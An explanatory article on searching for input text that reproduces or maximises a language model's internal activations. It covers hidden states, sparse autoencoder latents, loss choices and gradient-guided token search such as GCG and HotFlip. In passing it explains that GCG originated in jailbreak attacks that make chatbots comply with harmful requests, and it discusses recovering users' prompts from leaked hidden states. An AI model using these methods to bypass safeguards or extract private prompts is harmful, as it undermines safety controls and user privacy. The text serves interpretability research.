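# Searching for input text that reproduces a target internal activation in a language model

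## Tokens, activations and the search for matching text

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In doing so, it produces a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which researchers study to learn how the model works. Usually they put text in and record the resulting activations. Some researchers work backwards, starting with an activation and searching for text that produces it, either to recover something a person typed or to learn what a given part of the model responds to.

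### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the fixed units that the model takes as input. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and the full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), each word of the phrase "Thanks for all the" is one token, and the four tokens have the vocabulary numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

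The model stores an embedding matrix $E$, with one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up rows 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 turns the phrase into four vectors, the embeddings of its tokens. The lookup is equivalent to a multiplication. A one-hot vector represents "Thanks"; it is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in place 5 and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by $E$ gives row 5. This form is useful because several of the search methods need a derivative, which a lookup doesn't have.

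The four vectors then go through the layers, of which a small model has about 12 and a large one 96 or more. Each layer adds two terms to the vector at each position. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network transforms each position on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, write the update, without some rescaling steps, as

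$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

A hidden state is the vector a model holds at one token position after one layer. A four-token phrase in a 12-layer model therefore gives 48 hidden states. A hidden state had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and has 5,120 in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

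A model that predicts text from left to right must compute the state at each position without using later tokens, since otherwise the prediction would be trivial. A mask in the attention step ensures this. The output of attention at position $i$ is a weighted sum over positions, where each position's weight depends on a score for how well its vector matches the vector at $i$. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. So the state at "all" depends only on "Thanks for all", and it would be the same if the next token were "your" instead of "the".

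Two other sentences from Jurafsky and Martin make the consequence plain: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and the same sentence ending in "too wide". The word "it" refers to the chicken in one and to the road in the other. Yet the hidden states at "it" coincide at every layer, because the sentences differ only afterwards. Somebody who works back from that state can hope to recover the words up to "it" and nothing beyond them. (BERT, a Google model of 2018 on which much of the early work relied, is an exception. It has no such mask, and each of its states depends on the text on both sides.)

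### Directions, features and sparse autoencoder latents

A hidden state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which a person can interpret, so researchers look for simpler quantities inside it. The simplest is a direction, a vector $v$ in the space of hidden states. Researchers score a state $h$ by how far it points that way, usually with the dot product $h \cdot v$. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, constructed a direction for the gender of pronouns. They collected sentences containing "he" and "she", saved BERT's state at the pronoun, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and moving a state along it takes the state from the "he" side to the "she" side.

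Any vector defines a direction, but most directions correspond to nothing a person could name. The word "feature" refers to a direction or unit that researchers think represents one property of the input. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) examined a neuron, a single unit in one of the feed-forward networks, in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. It activates strongly on "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron looks like a feature for giving examples only when its activation is above 5. Below that level, many unrelated texts also activate it.

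Such mixed neurons are common, and the usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, with the directions nearly perpendicular to each other. A single neuron then helps represent several properties, so it makes more sense to study the directions than individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small network, trained separately, that rebuilds hidden states from a few active units at a time; each of these units is an SAE latent. For a state $x$, the activation of latent $i$ and the rebuilt state $\hat{x}$ are

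$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and training sets $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$. The training penalises two things, the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total activation of the latents. The second penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given token.

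Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The largest had about 34 million latents, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent fires on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When researchers amplify this latent in the model, its output keeps returning to the bridge, which is part of the reason to think the latent corresponds to a concept of the bridge. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless recommends "feature" as the more neutral word, since an interpretable unit need not be a concept.

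Most latents are less well known, and many are narrower. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes several in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One is active throughout passages about magnets, and another fires on the token "syn" and its spelling variants. Latents also don't account for everything in a state. Those of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of the model they studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

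Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly, called its maximally activating examples. The bridge latent got its label this way. When there are thousands of features to examine, the method takes little compute per feature because one pass over the collection covers them all. However, it can only return text that somebody has already written, and it doesn't help someone who has a single hidden state and wants to recover the text that produced it.

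### The inverse problem

Write $h(t)$ for the hidden state that a text $t$ produces at some chosen layer and position. Computing $h(t)$ from $t$ takes one run of the model. In the inverse problem a researcher has the model's weights and a target activation $a^*$, and wants the text. If the target is a whole hidden state, the task is to find

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \, \lVert h(t) - a^* \rVert$$

where $t$ ranges over sequences of tokens. If the target is a feature $f$, there is normally no particular value to hit, and the task is to make $f(t)$ as large as possible. The two versions differ in one respect that is easy to miss. A hidden state recorded from a real text has at least one solution, namely that text. Nothing guarantees that any text scores high on an arbitrary direction.

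Search-based inversion tries inputs and scores them. Another approach is to train a second model, an inverter, on pairs of texts and activations to write the text from the activation. The obvious tool for the search would be the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would change the score. Engineers train neural networks by taking repeated small steps along the gradient.

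Small steps do not work on text because words are discrete. Bäuerle and Wexler point out that a pixel can change from green to red through intermediate colours, each of them a valid pixel, but the word "green" has no such path to the word "red". One can apply the gradient to the embeddings, which are continuous, but after a single step the vector at a position is no longer a row of $E$. It is a soft token, a freely chosen vector that the model can process but that does not correspond to any text.

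Rounding each soft token to the nearest real one after optimisation worked poorly in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018). The average cosine between an optimised vector and the closest real-word embedding was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At that distance the rounded text has little to do with the optimised vectors, and it excited the target neurons less than ordinary sentences from a collection did.

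The remaining option is to try actual texts, but there are too many to test them all. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, which allows $256{,}000^{20}$ texts of 20 tokens, or roughly $10^{108}$. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about $10^{99}$ seconds, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Even changing a single token in a given 20-token text allows about five million alternatives, and scoring each one requires a run of the model. A practical search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it needs some indication of which ones to try.

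### Early attempts

The idea of optimising an input comes from computer vision. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and colleagues proposed adjusting the pixels of an image by gradient ascent until a chosen neuron responded as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures showed, for instance, that neurons in the lower layers of a vision network specialise in patterns such as stripes. Google's Deep Dream made the technique widely known in 2015, and it is still called "dreaming", as well as "feature visualization".

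Poerner and colleagues carried it over to text in 2018, on a network that was small even then: two recurrent networks (a design older than the transformer) trained on some 566,000 image captions. Since plain soft tokens had failed, they used a relaxation called Gumbel-softmax. Each position holds a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with weights $p$ that sum to one:

$$p = \text{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log q + g}{\tau}\right]$$

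Here $q$ is the distribution over words that the gradient adjusts, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the mixture is smooth, so gradient-based optimization works. As the temperature falls, almost all the weight shifts to one word.

On this network, the method found five-word inputs that activated the target neurons more strongly than the best five-word passages in the captions, and the difference was highly significant in all four comparisons. The inputs were not sentences. For a neuron tied to the word "race", the best passage in the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, while the optimised input was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.32 (the misspelling comes from the network's own dictionary). The optimised input shows that the neuron responds to motorcycle racing as well as horse racing, which the caption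 passage does not.

BERT proved much harder. In 2020, Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same relaxation to it, starting each run from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated the neuron most. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 as the sentence turned to gibberish. In others, it ended lower than it started. When they allowed only one word to change, they could see how the search failed. In one sentence, "hands" was the best possible word for the neuron, but the procedure gave it a very low weight early on. By the end, the only options left were word fragments such as "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded to "for" but hardly at all to the words with the closest embeddings, so the gradient did not guide the search toward "for".

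Their other experiment was more successful and closer to inversion in the strict sense. They fed BERT a sentence, saved the activations of an entire layer, and searched for an input that would reproduce them, starting from a random sentence of the same length. They recovered most of the words for early layers, but for later layers the search increasingly returned substitutes, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites".

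In later work on BERT's neurons, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes optimised one-word inputs for a random tenth of 9,216 neurons and concludes that single neurons do not stand for clear-cut units such as words. By then, people who attack language models had a better search procedure. They look for strings that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, and they had learned to do so by searching only among real tokens. Their best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients only to shortlist replacements for single tokens, then tests the replacements as real text. Thompson and colleagues observed that such an attack differs from a "dream" mainly in its target, which is the model's output for an attack and an internal activation for a dream. In January 2024 they adapted GCG to internal targets and added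 a preference for readable text. Later methods, including Cardoso and colleagues', mostly build on this adaptation.

Two separate questions remain: whether a search can find text that produces a given activation, and what that text shows about the activation. For example, a search on activations from BERT's later layers returned "venues" for "sites". Those layers may keep a word's meaning and discard its exact form. It is equally possible that the original word matched better and the search never reached it.

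## What counts as a match

Bäuerle and Wexler's search returned "venues" for "sites" because the two words produced similar activations. With a different measure of similarity, it might have returned another word. To interpret a search result, readers need to know which part of the model's internal state the researchers tried to match and how they scored each attempt.

### Four kinds of target

The most demanding target is the whole set of hidden states at one layer, one state for every token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, write it as a matrix with a row for each position. An attacker might get such a matrix from a leaked cache, or from a service that exposes a model's intermediate values. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, let $h_i(t)$ be the state at position $i$ and $a^*_i$ the target there. The natural loss, meaning the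 number that the search tries to make small, is the squared distance summed over positions:

$$L_{\text{all}}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i(t) - a^*_i \rVert^2$$

In Pythia-12B, the target for a 20-token text consists of 20 × 5,120 = 102,400 numbers. The number of rows also shows how many tokens the text has.

A search can instead aim at one state, usually the state at the last token, since attention has let that state draw on the whole text. The squared distance is then $\lVert h_n(t) - a^* \rVert^2$. The main alternative is cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors:

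$$L_{\cos}(t) = 1 - \frac{h_n(t) \cdot a^*}{\lVert h_n(t) \rVert \, \lVert a^* \rVert}$$

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tries to recover prompts from the internal states of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. It uses the squared distance by default (averaged over the entries, which only changes the scale), with cosine similarity as an alternative. The best settings for its method vary with the input and the model.

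If the target is a direction $v$ of length 1, the score is the dot product $h_n(t) \cdot v$, also called the projection. The search can maximize this score by minimizing the loss $-h_n(t) \cdot v$, or bring it to a chosen value $c$ by minimizing $(h_n(t) \cdot v - c)^2$.

The same two losses can be used when the target is the strength of one feature, $f(t)$. For an SAE latent, this strength is close to a projection. When the latent is active, its value determines only the projection of the state on the latent's weight vector $w$. When it is inactive, its value is zero however far the state lies below the cutoff. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so nearly every text satisfies a target of zero.

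Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) gave an early side-by-side statement of these losses, for image models, in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*. They treated reproducing and maximising activations as one problem with interchangeable losses. Reproducing uses the squared distance to the target divided by the target's squared length, and maximising uses a negative inner product. They also allowed a mask, a vector of ones and zeros that selects which entries have to match. If the mask has a single 1, only the value of that unit has to match, rather than the whole state.

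### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The target state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and its projection onto the direction (1, 0) is 3. Three texts produce the states (6, 8), (3, −10) and (4, 3).

| State | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine with (3, 4) | Projection on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (3, −10) | 14 | −0.59 | 3 |
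| (4, 3) | 1.4 | 0.96 | 4 |

The cosine loss is the same for (6, 8) and the target because they point in the same direction, even though (6, 8) is twice as long. In a search for a projection of 3, (3, −10) is a perfect match, although it is 14 away from the target and points largely in the opposite direction. The state (4, 3) is close on every measure but not perfect on any. In a search that maximises the projection, (6, 8) ranks highest in the table, above even the target.

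In two dimensions, only one point is at distance zero from the target, but the points with a cosine of 1 form a ray from the origin, and the points with a projection of 3 onto the horizontal axis form a vertical line. The difference is larger in a real model, where a state might have 5,120 numbers. A cosine of 1 with the target state still fixes everything except the length, while a projection fixes one number and leaves 5,119 free.

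How much a cosine constrains the state, however, depends on the vector it is measured against. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, looks for text that has the same effect as a steering vector, a vector added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. An earlier method, SSR, looks for text whose hidden state has a chosen cosine with the steering direction. In the example, the target (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0), but so do (6, 8) and (3, −4). Akar instead adds the steering vector to the hidden states of a plain prompt and minimises the squared distance to the result, which worked better in Akar's tests.

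Some scores combine projection and angle. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), another work on images, multiplies the projection by a power of the cosine, so that angle counts for more. If the target direction is (1, 0), the plain projection ranks (6, 8) above (4, 3), with scores of 6 and 4. Multiplying by the squared cosine reverses the order, because (6, 8) then scores 2.16 and (4, 3) scores 2.56.

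In practice a search rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide how close counts as a match. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) studies the set of texts that fall within a threshold of a target, and leaves both the distance measure and the threshold to the researcher. For a small model that counts letters, it divides the distance by the norm of the target activation. For part of its work on GPT-2, it uses one minus the cosine similarity. The threshold is 0.1 in both cases, but the two tests can give different results. If the target is (3, 4), the state (4, 3) fails the first test with a relative distance of 0.28 and passes the second with a cosine distance of 0.04.

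### Reproducing a value and maximising one

Maximising a feature's activation has no definite end point, unlike reproducing a state, so researchers compare the level they reach with the feature's strongest activation in a large collection of text. Cardoso and colleagues report the ratio of the two, as do Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) in *ContextBench*, a set of test tasks for this kind of search. A ratio above 1 means the text found activates the feature more strongly than anything in the collection.

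Text found by maximising a feature may be unlike the inputs that normally activate it. Even in ordinary text, the content that activates a feature most strongly can differ from the content that activates it moderately. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while its activations between 1.58 and 2.02 seem to relate to international conflict more broadly. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but at lower levels it also fires on "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space and on "enterprise" where the word refers to an aircraft carrier. A search that maximised the weapons feature would presumably return text about atomic bombs, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know why the feature had a value of 1.8 on a report about a border dispute.

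The problem gets worse outside the range of ordinary text. *Feature Visualization* (2017) found that unconstrained optimisation on an image model produces pictures full of noise, which activate a neuron in ways that do not occur in real life. The text with the highest activation (10.16) that Thompson and colleagues list for their "example" neuron contains the string "Thedate*KKril%). example,". The word "example" is informative, but the rest would be hard to interpret without already knowing what the neuron responds to. Thompson and colleagues warn that dreaming can mislead when the prompts with the highest activations do not represent how a feature typically works.

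Instead of maximising a feature's activation, the search could aim for a moderate value, with the loss $(f(t) - 1.8)^2$. However, many unrelated texts may activate a feature moderately, and the search will return whichever it reaches first. Maximising tends to give a more specific result, though it only shows what activates the feature most strongly.

### Choices that change the answer

Which texts count as a match can depend on where and how the researcher reads the activation, even when the target and the loss are fixed.

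**Layer and scale.** A tolerance that works at one layer may be too loose at another. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the smallest distance between the last-token states of any two prompts in a large sample. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 at the last layer. With a tolerance of 0.05, all the prompts would be distinguishable halfway through the model, but at least two would count as a match at the first layer. Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the target activation because the size of activations varies between layers.

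Dividing by the length does not help when a few entries account for most of that length. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. A search scored by squared distance could likewise match the dominant direction and miss much of the rest. For example, if the target is (100, 4) and the state is (100, −4), the relative distance is 0.08 and the cosine is 0.997. The state passes both of the 0.1 thresholds above even though its second entry has the wrong sign.

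Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and restoring it afterwards. A search could similarly leave that direction out of the loss. How much this matters depends on the model and the position. Excluding the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

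Normalisation can also make two losses equivalent. Thompson and colleagues subtract a mean from the state and divide by a standard deviation before maximising its projection. If these are the mean and standard deviation of the state's own entries, all normalised states have the same length, so ranking them by projection gives the same order as ranking them by cosine.

**Token position.** A feature has a value at every token, so scoring a whole text requires a rule for reducing those values to one. Cardoso and colleagues use the value at the last token. They point out that a search that only appends tokens could then produce "foo foo foo" for a latent that fires only on the token "foo", because only the newest token is scored at each step. Graham and colleagues use the maximum over all tokens, so one "foo" anywhere in the text is enough.

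The same choice arises for a hidden state. Huang and colleagues usually compare the target with the state at every position of a candidate text and keep the closest, so more texts can match than if the position were fixed. In one experiment with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they compare only the states at the final "to".

Akar reads the states at the tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt, whereas the words of a reply change from run to run.

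**One layer or several.** Akar also sums the loss over four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in a version of Gemma 2 2B). If the states at every position match exactly at one layer, all later layers match too, because the model computes them from those states. When only some positions have to match, later layers can still differ because attention brings in information from the rest of the text, so adding layers narrows the set of acceptable texts. In an unweighted sum, though, the layers with the largest differences count most.

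**A fixed part of the prompt.** Akar keeps the user's prompt unchanged and searches only for a suffix, normally of 20 tokens. The suffix is found for that prompt and may have a different effect after another one. Graham and colleagues fix the text on both sides. In one of their tasks, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, one sentence is open to change, and economists find the plan to be "rash" or "sound". The target here is an output of the model, the score of "rash" relative to "sound". The search raised this score with a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which primes the medical sense of "rash". This counted as a success because nothing in the loss depended on which sense of the word the researchers had in mind.

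### How much a match shows

The less of the state a target fixes, the more texts satisfy it. If a model stores a projection as a 16-bit number, the projection has at most 65,536 possible values. There are roughly $10^{108}$ texts of 20 Gemma tokens, so on average more than $10^{103}$ texts share each value. A state of 5,120 such numbers has about $10^{24{,}660}$ possible values, enough for each text to have its own. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in standard models, different texts almost surely produce different last-token states.

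Adding requirements further shrinks the set of matching texts. Cardoso and colleagues searched for texts that activate two latents at once, using the score $(f_i^{0.1} + f_j^{0.1})^{10}$. This score strongly favours balanced activations. Two activations of 4 score 4,096, while activations of 8 and 0 score 8. For a latent about Marvel films and one about magnets, the search found a text containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the Marvel character Tony Stark. The search failed for other pairs, possibly because two latents that each fire on a narrow string cannot both be strongly active at the same token.

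A single text found for a single feature is weak evidence about that feature. A vast number of other texts would have scored equally well, and much of this text's content may have nothing to do with the feature. A text that exactly matches a whole state is likely to contain much less incidental content.

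## How a gradient guides the choice of tokens

A search can use a gradient to choose which tokens to try. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give a rough estimate of how every possible single-token replacement would affect the loss. The estimate can be badly wrong, and search methods differ mainly in how they use it and whether they check it.

### Estimating every replacement at once

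Let $x_i$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, so that the token's embedding is $e_i = x_i E$. Let $L$ be the loss, for example the squared distance between the text's hidden state and the target. Every operation between the embeddings and the hidden state has a derivative, so the software that trains neural networks can also work back from the loss to the embeddings and return the gradient

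$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

This is a vector of $d$ numbers, one for each entry of the embedding, showing how fast the loss changes with that entry. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the embedding from row $E_a$ to row $E_b$. If the loss changed at a constant rate along the way, the effect of the swap would be

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot g_i$$

This is a first-order estimate, which means that it uses the slope of the loss at the current token and ignores any curvature.

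Differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector covers the whole vocabulary in one go:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = E\, g_i$$

The result has one entry per token, and the entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$ is the estimate above. The derivative is computed as if the entries of $x_i$ could be fractional, although in real text they never are. For a 20-token text, the entries fill a table of 20 rows and 256,000 columns. Within a row, the same current-token entry is subtracted for every replacement, so a search can rank the replacements by $E_b \cdot g_i$ alone. To compare swaps at different positions, it must subtract the current token's entry at each position.

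*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to find small character changes that fool a text classifier. The goal was to raise the loss, so the method looks for the largest positive value. In one example, a classifier labels a story about the Soweto township as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switches the label to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The method also handles insertions and deletions, which it treats as a series of replacements because every later character moves by one place.

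*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the estimate to the tokens of a prompt. It searched for a few fixed tokens that, placed after a film review, would lead a BERT-like model to fill in a blank with a word that reveals whether the review is positive. At each step it ranked the vocabulary by $E_b \cdot g_i$ for one position, ran the model on the top 10 or 100 tokens and kept the best. For RoBERTa, the search produced the tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers had written by hand. A person would be unlikely to choose those words, and it isn't obvious why they work.

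When the target is an activation, two situations produce a gradient of exactly zero. If the target is the hidden state at position 5, the attention mask prevents later tokens from affecting it, so rows 6 onwards of the table contain only zeros, and the search can ignore those positions. If the target is an SAE latent that is inactive on the current text, the latent is on the flat part of ReLU, where small changes to the input have no effect. Every entry in the table is then zero, so the ranking is arbitrary. The search can instead use the value before ReLU, $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, which has a slope even when the latent is off.

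### When the top-ranked token is the wrong one

Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, $(a, b)$, and that the model passes it through unchanged. The target is (1, 0), so the squared distance is

$$L = (a-1)^2 + b^2$$

The current token has the embedding (0, 0) and a loss of 1. The gradient of the loss is $(2(a-1),\, 2b)$, which at this point equals (−2, 0). Three other tokens are available.

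| Replacement | Predicted change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | −6 | +3 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | +4 | 5 |

The estimate ranks (3, 0) first, although choosing it would quadruple the loss, and ranks the perfect match, (1, 0), second. The estimated change for (0, 2) is zero, but the loss would rise to 5. The estimated drops of 6 for (3, 0) and 2 for (1, 0) are impossible, because the loss starts at 1 and a squared distance can't be negative.

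If $\delta$ is the difference between the new embedding and the old one, the exact change in this loss is $g \cdot \delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$. The error comes from the second term, which the estimate leaves out. Doubling the length of the step doubles the estimate but quadruples the error. The estimate therefore overstates how much the loss would fall for tokens that lie far away in the right direction, such as (3, 0). Smaller steps would reduce the error, but each step must end at the embedding of another token.

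In a real model, the missing part also depends on the rest of the text and on all the layers in between, so there is no simple correction. Cardoso and colleagues found that the estimate is also noisy for real SAE latents. It is still useful for narrowing down the candidate tokens, as long as the search then runs the model on the remaining candidates.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is built around this check. With an activation loss in place of its original output loss, the procedure is as follows:

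1. Start from a text of fixed length, often random tokens. Run the model up to the layer of the target and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest predicted decrease in loss.
3. Make $B$ copies of the text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
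4. Run the model on every copy and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

The method is "greedy" because it takes the best copy at every step without looking ahead. Each "coordinate" is a position in the text.

The random draw in step 3 gives every shortlisted token the same chance, whatever its rank. In the example above, a search that always took the top-ranked token would try only (3, 0). With a shortlist of two tokens, GCG tries (1, 0) about as often as (3, 0), and it finds the target the first time it tries (1, 0).

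Each copy differs from the current text in a single token, because each estimate is for one swap and may not hold when swaps are combined. For example, suppose a state is the sum of two numbers, one from each of two tokens. Both numbers are 0 and the target is 1. Changing either number to 1 matches the target exactly, but changing both gives 2, which is as far from the target as 0.

In the usual version, the best copy replaces the current text even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise between steps and the program has to store the best text so far. In a related method that predates GCG, He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, went through the positions in order, tested the 100 tokens with the best gradient values at each, and accepted a replacement only if it lowered the loss. Their search stopped when a full sweep through the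 text brought no improvement, and they ran it ten times from different random texts.

The procedure works with any differentiable loss. Thompson and colleagues use it to maximise a feature, with a shortlist of 512 tokens per position and 32 modified copies of each text. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a smaller search for pairs of tokens whose internal representations have a chosen degree of similarity. It starts with two copies of the same token and replaces only the second until the cosine between the two representations falls in the desired range.

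### The cost of a step

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 5.12 million possible single-token swaps. A typical GCG step tests about 512 of them, or one in 10,000. A shortlist of 512 tokens per position reduces the eligible swaps to 10,240, of which each step tests about 5%.

Almost all of the computing time goes into the tests. Shin and colleagues estimate that making the shortlist takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation in a step with 512 tests. A search of 300 steps needs about 154,000 tests. That is 3% of the number needed to test every possible single-token swap in the starting text once, and in those 300 steps the search can replace each token many times.

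HotFlip needs far fewer runs because it relies more heavily on the estimate. To make several changes, it keeps a small number of promising texts, computes a fresh gradient for each and adds up the estimated effects of successive changes. With $b$ texts and $r$ changes, it needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible change would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Errors in the estimate matter less for HotFlip than in a search for a particular hidden state, because an alphabet is small and a classifier is easy to fool.

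A search for a single unknown token needs no gradient, because it can try every token in the vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this with models that score a chatbot's answers. It tests every token as a one-token answer and uses GCG only for answers of two or three tokens. Gemma 2's vocabulary allows about 66 billion pairs of tokens, which is too many to test exhaustively.

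It is uncertain how much the gradient helps. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compares GCG with a random search that also tests 512 single-token swaps per step but draws them without a gradient. Both methods used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, to search for the text whose vector was most similar to that of a given image. Both found a good text within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly over the remaining 3,000. GCG raised the similarity more, but the two methods were so close on most other measures that Williams and colleagues ask why the gradient makes so little difference.

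One possible reason is that many different words bring a text a little closer to an image, so a random draw often finds a useful one. Random draws are less likely to work for a narrow target, such as a latent that fires only when one particular token is in the last position. A step with 512 random swaps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying that token there. If the token is on a shortlist of 512, the chance is about 5%. The gradient would therefore make the search several hundred times faster, but only if its estimate ranks the right token in the top 512 out of 256,000.

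### Soft tokens and mixtures

Other methods search the continuous space freely and convert the result to real tokens at the end. This lets them take the small steps for which gradients are reliable, but the conversion is difficult.

He and Glass measured how much the success rate can fall when a search converts its soft inputs to real tokens. They had trained a dialogue model on technical support chats and looked for inputs that would make it give one of 500 ordinary replies, each of which it was known to produce for some real input. They succeeded for 95% of the replies when they could choose the embeddings freely. They then optimised the one-hot vectors instead, with a penalty that pushes most entries towards zero, and succeeded for 63.4%. When they replaced each of these vectors with the token that had the largest entry, the success rate fell to 0%. The targets were outputs of a small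 recurrent network rather than activations of a transformer, but with any target, a soft input that reproduces it perfectly may give no information about which real tokens would work.

Soft tokens can still be useful. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recovers text one token at a time when the hidden state at every position is known. For each token, the method starts from the embedding of a random real token and adjusts it freely until the loss is low. It then chooses a real token and runs it through the model to check how well it reproduces the target. Because the earlier tokens are already in place, the method has only one vector to convert and can detect an error immediately. When a search has to convert 20 vectors together, the error in each one changes the context for those that follow. Akar also uses soft tokens as a benchmark, to estimate how close any input could come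 to a target.

A relaxation such as Gumbel-softmax keeps the search closer to real tokens by allowing only mixtures of them. Poerner and colleagues explain why simpler versions work less well. If the entries of the one-hot vector can take any value, they may become very large or negative, unlike anything the model saw in training. A plain softmax prevents that, but the best mixture may still spread its weight over many tokens, so Gumbel-softmax also needs a temperature that falls during the search.

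The token that ends up with all the weight may be the wrong one. In the two-number example, a mixture of one third (3, 0) and two thirds (0, 0) equals the target (1, 0), so its loss is zero. The gradient is also zero, so it gives the search no direction to move in. As the temperature falls, the token with the larger share takes all the weight, and the search returns (0, 0), with a loss of 1, even though the token (1, 0) was available. The search that Bäuerle and Wexler ran on BERT lost the word "hands" in a similar way.

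*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) treats the mixture weights as probabilities and optimises a distribution over texts, with separate token probabilities at each position. After optimisation, a researcher can draw many real texts from the distribution and test them, which is safer than relying on a single conversion. However, the token at each position is drawn independently, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" work equally well, the distribution also produces "New Angeles" and "Los York". Relaxations are still used despite this limitation. For example, *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) builds its search on a softmax mixture.

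### Repeated rounding

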